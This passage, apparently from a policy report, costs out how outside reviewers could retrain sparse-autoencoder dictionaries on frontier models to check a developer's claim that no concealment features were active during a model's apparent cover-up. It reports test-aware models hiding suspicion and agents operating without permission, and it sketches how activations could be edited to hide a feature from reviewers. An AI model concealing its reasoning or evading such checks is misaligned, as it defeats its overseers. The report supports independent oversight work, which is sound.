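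Width can cause a similar problem even at full precision, where the error on the large tokens was 2.8 times the error on ordinary tokens at 32,768 features and 17 times at 131,072. Among twelve low-precision dictionaries of different widths and training lengths, this ratio ranged from 8 to about 5,500, yet their benchmark scores all fell between 0.775 and 0.792. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a wide dictionary works on an unusual transcript.

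The study measured quality only for dictionaries of up to 524,288 features. Its million-feature run lasted 200 steps, or about 0.8 million tokens. That run showed that training at this size fits and runs on one GPU, but not that it produces good features.

For the medium run, an eight-GPU node has enough memory to keep the optimizer state at 16 or 32 bits, which is safer than 8 bits. Going from 16 to 8 bits would save only 28 GiB. A reviewer could still use 16-bit weights for speed. Developers should report these settings along with the sparsity rule, since two dictionaries that differ only in precision may give different results on the disputed tokens.

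### Switch sparse autoencoders

Sparse kernels leave the encoder's forward pass as the main cost. Mudide and colleagues reduce that too, by dividing the dictionary into N smaller ones called experts. A small network called a router looks at each activation and sends it to one expert, which computes sums for its own features only. Ignoring the router, which is tiny, the cost becomes

operations ≈ 12 × d × n × T ÷ N

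On GPT-2, switch autoencoders often reached the same reconstruction error as ordinary TopK dictionaries with about a tenth of the computing power. Their experts can also run on separate GPUs, which suits large training runs.

However, a switch autoencoder needs more features than an ordinary one to reach the same error. At equal width its error was higher, partly because several experts had to learn the same common features. In switch autoencoders, 5 to 10 percent of features had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with almost none in ordinary autoencoders. The loss of quality was small in the one test on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, where a switch autoencoder with eight experts explained 95.5 percent of the variance, against 96.1 percent for a TopK autoencoder of the same width.

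Routing makes the cover-up claim harder to check. An expert's features are inactive on any activation that the router sends to another expert. Suppose three experts have a concealment feature and a fourth does not. A reviewer who monitors only the closest match would miss activity in the other two. If the router sent the disputed token to the fourth expert, no concealment feature could be active. The reviewer would have to look for matches in every expert and note which expert handled each disputed token.

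Switch autoencoders are therefore a reasonable way to search a very wide dictionary for leads, but they are awkward for confirming that a feature was inactive and a poor choice for rerunning a developer's TopK recipe. Mudide and colleagues tested them mainly on GPT-2, with 24,576 features in many comparisons, so the saving at the width of the large run is a guess.

Vafaii and colleagues try to reduce the amount of training text instead. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder and finds the active features for each activation by repeatedly adjusting them. It took 12 to 14 times as long per token as BatchTopK, a common variant of TopK. A BeFOND dictionary with 524,288 features matched Google DeepMind's published dictionaries on the 113 concept-detection tasks after about 6 million tokens, compared with the 8 billion used to train Google's.

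This comparison probably exaggerates the saving, because BatchTopK dictionaries trained on only 50 million tokens also scored about as well as Google's. The benchmark seems too easy to show how much text a dictionary needs. BeFOND detected rare features better in tests on artificial data, where the correct features were known. But 6 million tokens would probably contain no example of a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens.

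### Failures that appear late

A narrow test run will miss problems that appear only at large widths or after long training. The most familiar of these is dead features. In dense training, a dead feature takes as much computing as a live one, so if features in the large run died at Anthropic's rate instead of OpenAI's, the computing per live feature would be 2.7 times as high.

Shabalin and Piotrowski traced one such failure to the starting weights, which their JumpReLU code made smaller for wider dictionaries. At a million features, the small starting weights and the sparsity penalty together left directions close to zero length in 66 percent of the features that matched no single neuron. Their TopK code used starting weights of the same size at every width, and nearly all of its million features stayed active.

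The number of active features can also drift. When chanind-goodfire trained dictionaries with learned thresholds, aiming for 100 active features per token, the full-precision version ended with 17, the version with 8-bit optimizer state ended with 70, and the version that also used stochastic rounding ended with 86. This did not show up in the training loss. In the low-precision versions, rounding had erased most of the small updates to the thresholds. In a short test with one seed, keeping the optimizer state for the thresholds in full precision largely fixed this. Since the number of active features affects how often features recur, unnoticed drift could make a reviewer miss a feature that the developer's recipe would normally find.

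Large runs can also become unstable. Gao and colleagues had to cap the size of the gradients to stop training on GPT-4 from diverging at higher learning rates. In rare cases, the extra loss term for dead features produced an invalid number that could have ruined the run, so their code replaced such values with zero. They found that the highest workable learning rate falls with the square root of the width, so the highest rate that works for the small run would be about 11 times too high for the large one.

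The best precaution is a short trial at full width. For the large run, a trial on 100 million tokens would take about 270 GPU-hours, or 0.25% of the total. That is long enough to count dead features, check whether the number of active features drifts, and find a safe learning rate. It won't catch faults that occur once in several billion tokens, so the reviewer also needs to save the weights and optimizer state regularly. Each copy takes up about 2.9 TB in full precision, but without one, a crash halfway through would waste 54,000 GPU-hours.

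## The full cost of three example runs

At $3 per GPU-hour, one successful small run costs about $300, one medium run about $3,000, and one large run between $70,000 and $340,000. A reviewer would spend more in practice, because these totals leave out staff, storage, and every run except the successful one. Losing 54,000 GPU-hours of the large run to a crash would waste about $160,000.

### The price of a GPU-hour

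Renting an H100 cost about $3 an hour in late 2026. The page for Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* lists it at $3.10 on November 21, and a week later EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported $2.95. The history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the price falling from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then barely changing up to March 2026.

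The price a reviewer pays depends on where it rents. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 an hour for completed rentals from neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) in mid-October, but a median advertised price of $3.53. The two figures come from different samples, so the gap isn't only a discount from bargaining. IntuitionLabs checked providers' price lists in October and found $3.99 at Lambda and Runpod and $6.88 for on-demand rental from Amazon.

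GPUs are not always available at these prices. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* was describing a sudden oversupply. But EconoTimes recorded rising H100 and H200 prices in the last week of that month, so it is hard to say where prices are heading.

Newer GPUs are not clearly better value than the H100. A B200 can do about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per hour as an H100. At Silicon Data's price of $6.94, it costs 2.2 times as much, so the two are roughly equal in value. At the $9.52 that EconoTimes reported a week later, it costs 3.2 times as much, and the H100 is the better choice for training a dictionary. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but cost $6.88 in late November, after rising almost 15 percent in a week. Its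 extra memory helps hold the frontier model during harvesting, but a reviewer has little reason to pay for it when training the dictionary.

### One run of each size

The basic sum is

cost = price per GPU-hour × (harvesting hours + training hours)

The medium run on a model like Kimi K2 costs $3 × (480 + 500) = $2,940. The hours in the table assume Goodfire's harvesting speed and, for dense training, 15 percent of an H100's peak speed.

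| Run | Harvesting hours | Training hours | Total GPU-hours | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80 | 11 | 91 | $270 |
| Medium | 480 | 500 | 980 | $2,900 |
| Large, sparse kernels at best | 6,300 | 18,000 | 24,300 | $73,000 |
| Large, dense training | 6,300 | 108,000 | 114,300 | $343,000 |

Harvesting accounts for almost nine tenths of the small run's cost, while training accounts for about 95 percent of the cost of the large run with dense code. The price of H200s therefore affects the small run most. If the reviewer harvests on H200s at $6.88 and trains on H100s at $3, the small run roughly doubles to $580, the medium run rises to $4,800, and the dense large run rises by only 7 percent.

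A bigger model raises the cost too. With Kimi K3, the medium run needs about 1,500 hours of harvesting and costs $6,000 in total. A closed model with activations twice as long as Kimi K2's, running at a fifth of the speed, would need about 2,400 hours of harvesting and 1,000 of training, which would cost $10,200. Both sums are small for a single medium run, even if the guess about the closed model is off by a factor of three.

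### What a single run leaves out

A reviewer needs to train several dictionaries with different seeds to tell whether a feature is missing only because of an unlucky seed. For the small and medium runs, the estimates assume three seeds in the low case and nine in the high case; for the large run, they assume one and three. The large run gets fewer because its main use is to search for features missing from the developer's dictionary. A suspicious feature is worth investigating even if only one seed finds it, and cheaper runs can help test it if it is common enough to appear in a narrower dictionary.

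The reviewer also needs trial runs to set the learning rate and the sparsity. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) suggests how many settings a careful team might try. It describes more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, but Google DeepMind released over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, or about five of each. For the small and medium runs, the low case has five trials, each on a tenth of the text, which together equal half a full run. The high case tries five sparsity settings with three learning rates each, for 15 trials. Each uses a fifth of the text, so together they equal three full runs.

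Trials for the large run need to be longer. OpenAI's features at that width began to pass simple tests only after about 10 billion tokens, so a trial that checks quality must be a quarter as long as a full run. The low case includes two of these trials and the high case includes four.

Some runs will fail because of crashes, bad settings or bugs that nobody notices until the end. The low case allows for half a run lost to failures, and the high case allows for one failed run for every four that succeed. The high case also includes harvesting the activations twice, in case the first set comes from the wrong snapshot or has mislabelled positions.

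A reviewer who doesn't know which layer to use has to train more dictionaries. In the high case for the small and medium runs, the reviewer records five candidate layers and trains one dictionary on each of the four that turn out to be wrong. For the large run, the reviewer would first train small dictionaries to choose the layer, at negligible cost.

| Training, counted in full runs | Small and medium, low | Small and medium, high | Large, low | Large, high |
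|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs, one per seed | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Trial runs | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Other candidate layers | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed runs | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 20 | 2 | 5 |

The storage and staff costs are based on assumptions rather than published figures. They assume that storage costs $25 per terabyte per month, for one month in the low case and three in the high case, and that an engineer costs $20,000 per month including overheads. The small run might take one engineer one to three months, and the medium run might take one engineer two to six months. The large run might take four engineers three to six months because it needs software that can spread one dictionary across hundreds of GPUs.

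The low case keeps the price of $3 per GPU-hour. The high case uses $6.88, which was both the H200 price in late November and Amazon's on-demand price for an H100. For the large run, the low case also assumes sparse kernels, and the high case assumes dense training.

| Run | GPU-hours | GPU cost | Storage | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, low | 124 | $370 | $140 | $20,000 | $21,000 |
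| Small, high | 380 | $2,600 | $2,100 | $60,000 | $65,000 |
| Medium, low | 2,480 | $7,400 | $830 | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| Medium, high | 10,960 | $75,000 | $12,000 | $120,000 | $208,000 |
| Large, low | 42,300 | $127,000 | $11,000 | $240,000 | $378,000 |
| Large, high | 552,600 | $3.8 million | $33,000 | $480,000 | $4.3 million |

Staff time affects the total most in the small and medium runs. In the medium run, increasing the work from two months to six adds $80,000. Increasing the number of full training runs from 4 to 20 adds only $24,000 at $3 an hour, and paying $6.88 an hour instead of $3 in the low case adds less than $10,000. A team that has already built a harvesting system could finish much faster than these figures assume, and a team that has never run a trillion-parameter model could take much longer.

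The cost of the large run depends most on the quality of the training code. Replacing sparse kernels with dense training adds $540,000 to the low case, more than doubling it. In the high case, sparse kernels at their best would save $3.1 million. The GPU price also matters, but a buyer of half a million GPU-hours would normally negotiate a contract instead of paying Amazon's on-demand rate. At $3 per GPU-hour, the high total falls to $2.2 million.

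Repeating a run with a new random seed is cheap for the smaller dictionaries but expensive for the largest. Another medium run costs $1,500 if the activations are already on disk. Another large run costs $54,000 if sparse kernels perform at their best, or $324,000 with dense training.

### When to keep the activations

Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again, and they expected this to hold in general. The saving is smaller for a reviewer who rents everything. At the prices assumed here, storing the medium run's activations costs $825 a month and harvesting them again costs $1,440, so storage costs as much as a second harvest after about 53 days. The break-even point is the same for the small and large runs because both costs grow in proportion to the number of tokens. The reviewer should therefore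 store the activations during the training runs and delete them soon afterwards if it will still have access to the model.

The medium run doesn't need especially fast storage. On one node of eight H100s, it would read 33 TB in about 63 hours, or 0.15 GB per second. Google needed to read more than 1 GiB per second to keep a single dictionary for Gemma 2 9B supplied with activations. The medium run can read more slowly because its dictionary is wider, so each activation takes longer to process.

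Several runs can also share the same reads. Google's system loads activations into a common buffer, and many training jobs take their batches from it. Giving each seed its own shuffle of the text would require separate reads.

### Why most features can stay unlabelled

These totals don't include the cost of labelling every feature in the dictionary. At five minutes per feature, people would need about 87,000 hours to label the medium dictionary, or about 44 years of full-time work for one person. A language model could do it far more cheaply. If labelling a feature uses 5,000 tokens of example passages and explanation, then at Silicon Data's average market price of $0.65 per million tokens, labelling would cost about $430 for the small dictionary, $3,400 for the medium one and $55,000 for the large one. Using a stronger model, or adding a second pass to test the labels, would cost more.

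A reviewer who wants to check one specific feature can skip nearly all of this. If the developer shares the direction of its concealment feature, the reviewer's software can compare it with every direction in the new dictionary. For the medium dictionary, that takes about 15 billion operations, or well under a second on a GPU. People then need to label only the few closest matches.

Without the developer's direction, the reviewer can start from the transcript and label only the features active on the relevant tokens. Suppose the cover-up claim concerns 20 tokens, with 64 features active on each. At most 1,280 features then need a label, however wide the dictionary is, and a language model could write the labels for about $4. The same approach works for a claim that no concerning features were active at a particular moment, since the reviewer only needs to know what was active then. Labelling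 every feature makes sense if the reviewer wants to monitor many transcripts for many concepts, but that is closer to the developer's job.

### How the estimates compare with published totals

The Gemma Scope dictionaries are a good test of the training formula because Google published their widths, the amount of text and the total computing used. Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20 percent of the computing that OpenAI spent on training GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, so 20 percent is 6.3 × 10^22. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), instead gives about 15 percent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. That share is 6.5 × 10^22 operations, using the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token with 9 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens.

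The formula 12 × d × n × T gives a total of about 1.2 × 10^22 operations for one version of each dictionary that Google lists, or 6.0 × 10^22 for five versions with different sparsity. This matches Google's total more closely than the inputs justify, since Google gives only rounded totals and the number of versions probably varied, but it is still strong evidence that the formula counts the arithmetic correctly. Running the Gemma models over the text would have added only a percent or two.

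The same paper suggests that the time estimates are high for expert engineers. With 131,072 features, Google's code processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPU v3 chips, an older Google processor. Eight of these chips have about the same combined peak speed as one H100, and the code reached 50.8 percent of that peak. At that efficiency, the medium run would need 150 hours of dense training instead of 500, and the large run 32,000 instead of 108,000. One large run would then cost about $115,000 without any sparse kernels. These figures aren't a safe basis for a reviewer's budget, because Google's chips are different and its dictionary was much narrower. Still, the top of the range for the large run seems to be due more to inefficient code than to the amount of computation required.

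The suite was expensive mainly because it covered so much. Gemma 2 2B and 9B have 68 layers between them. Google trained dictionaries at three points in each layer, mostly at two widths and about five levels of sparsity:

68 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 2,040

This is close to the 2,000 or so that Google released. The coverage helps researchers trace a computation from layer to layer through the whole model, but a reviewer of the cover-up claim needs a dictionary at only one point in one layer. Training a single dictionary of 131,072 features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, with 8 billion tokens, takes about 1/1,400 of the computing used for the suite. At the 15 percent efficiency assumed for the three example runs, that is 84 H100-hours, which cost $250.

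A wide dictionary can cancel out the compute saved by training on only one layer. If checking a claim requires 16 million features, one run on a model like Kimi K2 takes 5.8 × 10^22 operations, nearly as many as Google's entire Gemma Scope suite.

The difference in storage is greater. Gemma Scope took up about 20 PiB, or 22,500 TB, which would cost about $560,000 a month at the price assumed here, though Google presumably pays less for its own disks. One point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B accounted for about 100 TiB of that. For each token, Goodfire stored twice as many numbers in less space, because Google used four bytes per number and Goodfire compressed its files.

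Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) includes dictionaries and transcoders for every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters. That is equivalent to about 67 medium dictionaries, at 15 billion parameters each. The large dictionary has 241 billion parameters, almost a quarter of Google's total. The announcement does not give the number of training tokens, so the amount of computing and its cost can't be calculated from the parameter count.

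Academic runs cost much less. The small dictionaries in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* took about three H100-hours each, or $9 at $3 an hour. The cross-layer transcoder that Draye and colleagues trained on Llama 3.2 1B took 136 H100-hours, or about $410. These runs are cheap partly because harvesting from such small models costs almost nothing. For a reviewer of a frontier model, harvesting alone would cost $240 for the small run and $1,440 for the medium one.

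The market price of tokens supports the harvesting estimate. At $3 per GPU-hour, Goodfire's speed works out to $0.48 per million tokens, a little below the average of $0.65 that customers paid in late November. That average covers models of many sizes and includes output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. Even so, it suggests that running 3 billion tokens of text through a large model costs thousands of dollars, not hundreds of thousands, when the model's operator does the work.

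## Whether outside reviewers and safety institutes could afford it

Most established reviewers could pay for a medium run, and the UK government could pay for a large one. Access is a harder problem, because outsiders can rarely read the activations of a closed frontier model and often have only days to test it.

### Budgets and computing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the government's technology department, has the most public funding. It reports a budget of £66 million per financial year, over 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October but did not give the period it covers.

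The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) also guarantees AISI its own allocation on the national AI Research Resource, to use as it chooses. The resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each chip contains a GPU of the same generation as the H100, so the whole machine supplies about 131,000 GPU-hours a day. The roadmap does not specify the size of AISI's allocation, but a small one would be enough to retrain a dictionary.

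The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million a year and the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000. The table compares the earlier cost totals with these figures, converting pounds to dollars at $1.30 to the pound.

| Run | Total cost | Share of AISI's yearly funding | Share of CAISI's yearly budget | Equivalent in technical staff | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
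|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, high | $65,000 | 0.08% | 0.4% | 2 months of one person | 4 minutes |
| Medium, low | $48,000 | 0.06% | 0.3% | 7 weeks of one person | 27 minutes |
| Medium, high | $208,000 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 7 months of one person | 2 hours |
| Large, low | $378,000 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 13 months of one person | 8 hours |
| Large, high | $4.3 million | 5% | 29% | 12 people for a year | 4 days |

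AISI can afford all three runs. CAISI can afford the small and medium ones, but it would need efficient code to afford the large one. GPU time for the large run costs between $127,000 and $3.8 million. In IFP's cost model, about 7 percent of the total budget goes to computing, which would give CAISI roughly $1 million a year. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists CAISI's budget as $11.0 million before outside loans and the fiscal 2027 request as $28.0 million. At the same 7 percent share, the requested budget would provide about $1.9 million for computing, still less than the high estimate for the large run.

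The budgets of the EU AI Office and of two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, are harder to determine, so salaries are a better basis for comparison. An organisation with a few dozen researchers could probably spare one of them for seven months to complete a medium run. A large run at the high estimate would cost as much as a year's salary for 12 researchers, which would displace much of a small evaluator's other work.

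University groups in the UK can get the computing free from UKRI, the country's main public research funder. Its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours per project, to use within three months, and aims to provide access about a month after a group applies. The award easily covers a small run or the low estimate for a medium one. The high estimate for a medium run is 10,960 GPU-hours, slightly over the limit, but groups that have nearly used up their hours can request 50 percent more.

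Larger awards could cover the large run. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* has offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, enough for one large run with dense training. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* has offered up to 1.4 million, more than twice the high estimate, but for scientific priorities such as fusion and medical research. These schemes provide no money for staff, and a large run needs $240,000 to $480,000 of engineering. Every call for access to Isambard-AI has also attracted more demand than the machine could meet, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. The Alignment Project, which the UK government launched to fund research on controlling AI, offers grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud credits.

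### What reviewers have been allowed to see

Even with free GPU-hours, a reviewer still needs access to a closed model's activations to train a dictionary on them. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, reviewers send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access includes all activations, the gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of frontier models often had only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.

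*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says access to model internals is "currently highly limited" and depends on the developer's discretion. But it cites pre-deployment tests by CAISI and AISI, and pilots with METR and Apollo Research, as examples of deeper access.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes one of the most open reviews on record. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and a wide range of unpublished information. METR's summary of what the companies provided does not list activations. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact their own information or drop out silently before approving its use. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

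Apollo Research tests models for deception and has worked with all the frontier developers before their releases. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which it wrote with the AI auditing organisation AVERI, argues that outside evaluators should get activations by default when a model may recognise that it is being tested. It cites Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 0.8 percent of cases, while Anthropic's analysis of its activations found signs of unspoken suspicion in 6.5 percent, so a reviewer who could read only the text would have missed most of this suspicion.

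None of these accounts describes an outsider recording activations in bulk from a closed frontier model. The AI Security Institute has staff who could use such recordings. Its 2026 advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, is for a Model Transparency team that uses sparse autoencoders and probes and reviews developers' safety cases. The advert offers access to several models before release, but mentions open-weight models in describing the team's experiments.

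European rules could change this. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues think full white-box access corresponds only to the most demanding of the code's three standards, the one that goes beyond the current state of the art. Separately, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself and request access through suitable technical means. METR, Apollo Research and universities have no such legal route to a closed model.

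For now, a university group can collect activations freely only from open-weight models. This restriction matters less than it used to. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Reviewers can therefore test, on models not far behind the frontier, whether dictionaries give reliable evidence. But those tests cannot settle whether Mythos Preview represented its own actions as concealment.

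### Fitting a run into a short review

Outside reviewers are also limited by time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used Claude to compile how long outside evaluators had with each model, then spot-checked the results. The table lists some of those periods, along with the minimum that the EU's code considers appropriate for most evaluations, and shows runs that would fit within each.

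| Time available | Example | Run that would fit | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 working days | AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 | Small, nine seeds | 1 day on 8 GPUs |
| 7 to 8 days | METR, GPT-4.5; AISI, Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium, three seeds | 3 days on 32 GPUs |
| 3 weeks | METR, GPT-5 | Large, one seed | 2 to 9 days on 512 GPUs |
| 20 business days | EU code of practice | Large, two seeds | 3 to 18 days on 512 GPUs |

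These times are for a model like Kimi K2, with code that already works and no failed runs. They also exclude trial runs, which could take several more days for the large dictionary. A team that started writing its harvesting code on the first day would run out of time in any of these reviews. Apollo Research faced a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6 and gave no formal assessment, because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

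A reviewer can prepare by building the whole system on an open-weight model. Adapting it to a closed model would still take work, because developers use their own inference software, which outsiders cannot modify as Goodfire modified SGLang. The developer would have to supply a tested way to record activations or lend an engineer who could build one.

Few people have done this work on very large models. Anthropic and OpenAI trained the best-documented dictionaries with more than 10 million features. In its job advert, AISI lists interpretability experience on models too big for one machine's memory as useful, but it does not expect every candidate to have it. AISI expects to hire for the role at £85,000 to £95,000 a year, or about $11,000 a month including pension contributions but not other overheads. IFP estimates that CAISI would pay about $29,000 a month for each technical employee, including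 overheads. The cost totals assume $20,000 a month, which is between these two figures, but failing to fill the job is a bigger risk than getting that figure wrong.

Reviewers can still check a developer's claim about a feature after the model is released, if the developer keeps the relevant snapshot and lets them use it. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable access to the same model, even after newer versions replace it, is important for independent replication. For the cover-up claim, three months with the right snapshot after release would be more useful than one hurried week before it. However, a problem found after release cannot inform the decision to release the model.

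### Four ways to arrange access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about sharing activations. The number of values in each one reveals part of the model's architecture, which outsiders would otherwise have to infer from evidence such as token probabilities. Billions of activations paired with their text could also help a competitor imitate the model. Transferring the activations is less of an obstacle, at least for the medium run, where it would take about seven hours over a 10-gigabit connection.

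Reviewers and developers could handle this in at least four ways. The division of costs in the table is a guess at the most likely terms.

| Arrangement | Who would probably pay | Independence the reviewer loses | How the developer could bias the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer works inside the developer's systems | Developer supplies GPUs and support; reviewer pays its own staff | Developer can watch every experiment and controls the tools and what leaves | Provide the wrong snapshot, or restrict experiments that look unfavourable |
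| Developer harvests and hands over activations | Developer pays for harvesting; reviewer pays for storage and training | Reviewer has to trust a recording it did not make | Omit documents, record another layer, or edit the activations |
| Developer runs the reviewer's code under observation | Developer supplies GPUs, perhaps for a fee; reviewer pays for the code and the observers | Developer sees the code first and may vet the output | Alter the inputs, or repeat runs and report only the best |
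| Institute hosts the weights | Institute pays for GPUs, storage and security | Very little after delivery, apart from the terms of the agreement | Deliver altered weights or a different version |

Handing over activations gives a dishonest developer the most room to interfere. Suppose it claims that no concerning features were active, and wants to hide a direction u, scaled to length 1. It could replace every activation x with

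x′ = x − (x·u)u

The edited activations have no component along u, so no dictionary trained on them could learn that direction. But a reviewer who didn't know u could still find it with principal component analysis, because the activations don't vary along it. If the developer added random values of about the usual size along u, the activations would vary in that direction again and the edit would be much harder to detect.

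A better safeguard is to check part of the recording directly. The reviewer chooses the text and, after the developer delivers the recording, picks a few hundred passages at random. An observer then watches the developer process them again. The new activations should match the originals, apart from small rounding differences. If the developer had edited 5 percent of the passages, a random check of 100 would miss all the edited ones about 0.6 percent of the time. The observer still has to confirm that the developer is running the right model, because the wrong model could produce matching activations both times.

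For a released model, the reviewer can compare token probabilities from the observed system with those from the public service, if the service provides them. This does not work for the early version of Mythos Preview in the cover-up episode, because Anthropic never released it. The reviewer could instead ask for the probability that the supplied snapshot assigns to each token in the disputed transcript. The snapshot that produced the transcript should usually assign its tokens higher probabilities than a different version would. This check would probably detect the substitution of a very different version, but it might miss a snapshot from slightly earlier or later in training.

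Outright tampering is probably a smaller risk than the developer's ordinary choices about which data to share. A developer could honestly decide that some transcripts are too sensitive, and those might be the ones that contain the rare behaviour. The reviewer should ask the developer to list everything it withheld, by category and number of tokens.

If the reviewer's code runs inside the developer's systems, the activations don't have to be exported, and only the trained dictionary and the feature strengths on the disputed transcripts would need to leave. A medium dictionary is about 30 GB at two bytes per weight, roughly a thousandth the size of the activations it was trained on. The reviewer should fix the code and seeds beforehand and keep a digital fingerprint of each, so that the developer cannot quietly repeat the training until it gets a convenient result.

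An earlier Apollo Research article suggests using privacy-preserving technology that lets evaluators run algorithms on a model's internals without copying them. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations. Ordinary controls, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and staff who supervise visitors, are more practical today. These controls take up the developer's time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each review.

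Hosting the weights gives an institute the most freedom, but also makes it responsible for protecting them. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs at least sixteen H200s, which would cost about $79,000 a month at November's price, an amount AISI could afford. Security would be the larger obstacle, since a thief who copied the weights would have the whole model. Isambard-AI has almost 4,000 users, so a developer would want strong guarantees before putting an unreleased model on it. Apollo Research suggests keeping the weights in a secure room. RUSI, a British defence think tank, worked with 39 experts to match types of access with their risks and possible safeguards (RUSI, 2026), which developers and institutes could use as a starting point for negotiation.

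For a closed model, having the developer run the reviewer's code under observation looks like the best compromise. It keeps the most sensitive data in place and lets the reviewer control the text, the training settings and the test for a match. Working inside the developer's systems would be better when the reviewer expects to change the experiment often, because each change to approved code could take up a day of a short review.

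### Whether retraining deserves the money

Advocates of deeper access make a strong case for independent work on activations. Apollo Research argues that reading a model's reasoning is no longer enough, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Charnock and colleagues add that independent replication makes it harder for a developer to publish only its most favourable runs. Neither recommends retraining a dictionary, but both arguments apply to it. The case is stronger because relatively few features recur between dictionaries trained with different seeds.

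Other priorities compete for the same people and access. IFP's plan for a fully funded CAISI would cost $84 million a year, including $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to monitor AI progress and run tests. The plan mentions interpretability mainly as a field where CAISI's experts should collaborate with other researchers. METR used its unusual access to investigate whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. Neither IFP nor METR opposes retraining dictionaries, but their choices show how much other work reviewers have. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, warns that Apollo Research, METR and CAISI already lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

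The value of retraining a dictionary also depends on how much the developer's argument relies on features. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview draws on monitoring, testing and experience with earlier models. In discussing those earlier models, it describes the "limited amount" of white-box investigation as further reassurance. A reviewer could spend months retraining a dictionary without testing most of such an argument. Cammarata's doubts about whether features are the right units would be another reason to spend the time elsewhere.

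When a decision to release a model depends on a claim that no concerning features were active, AISI could justify a medium run with several seeds, and even a large run if the developer gave it enough time. CAISI would do better to ask the developer to provide the computing power and save its own budget for staff. A university group can contribute most by filling the gap in the seed studies and measuring how often safety-relevant features recur in large open-weight models.

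## Cheaper replications that still train a dictionary

A reviewer who can't pay for several medium runs, or who has the model for only a few days, can still train something smaller. The table lists prices for five partial replications on a model like Kimi K2, assuming $3 per GPU-hour and the same harvesting and training speeds as earlier.

| Replication | Version priced | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of one medium run |
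|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower dictionary | 131,072 features, 0.5 billion tokens | 91 | $270 | 9% |
| Text chosen for the claim | Same size, trained on agent transcripts | 114 | $340 | 12% |
| Fine-tuned dictionary | 1,048,576 features, 100 million tokens | 33 | $100 | 3% |
| Several small dictionaries | Nine seeds sharing one set of activations | 179 | $540 | 18% |
| Same recipe on an open-weight model | Medium run on Kimi K2 | 980 | $2,900 | 100% |

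Repeating the recipe on an open-weight model saves no GPU time, but the reviewer doesn't have to negotiate access. These prices exclude staff, who would cost more than the computing in every row.

### A narrower dictionary

The reviewer harvests activations from the developer's layer as usual but trains only 131,072 features, while the developer may have trained millions. Most of the $270 is spent on harvesting, so an even narrower dictionary would save little.

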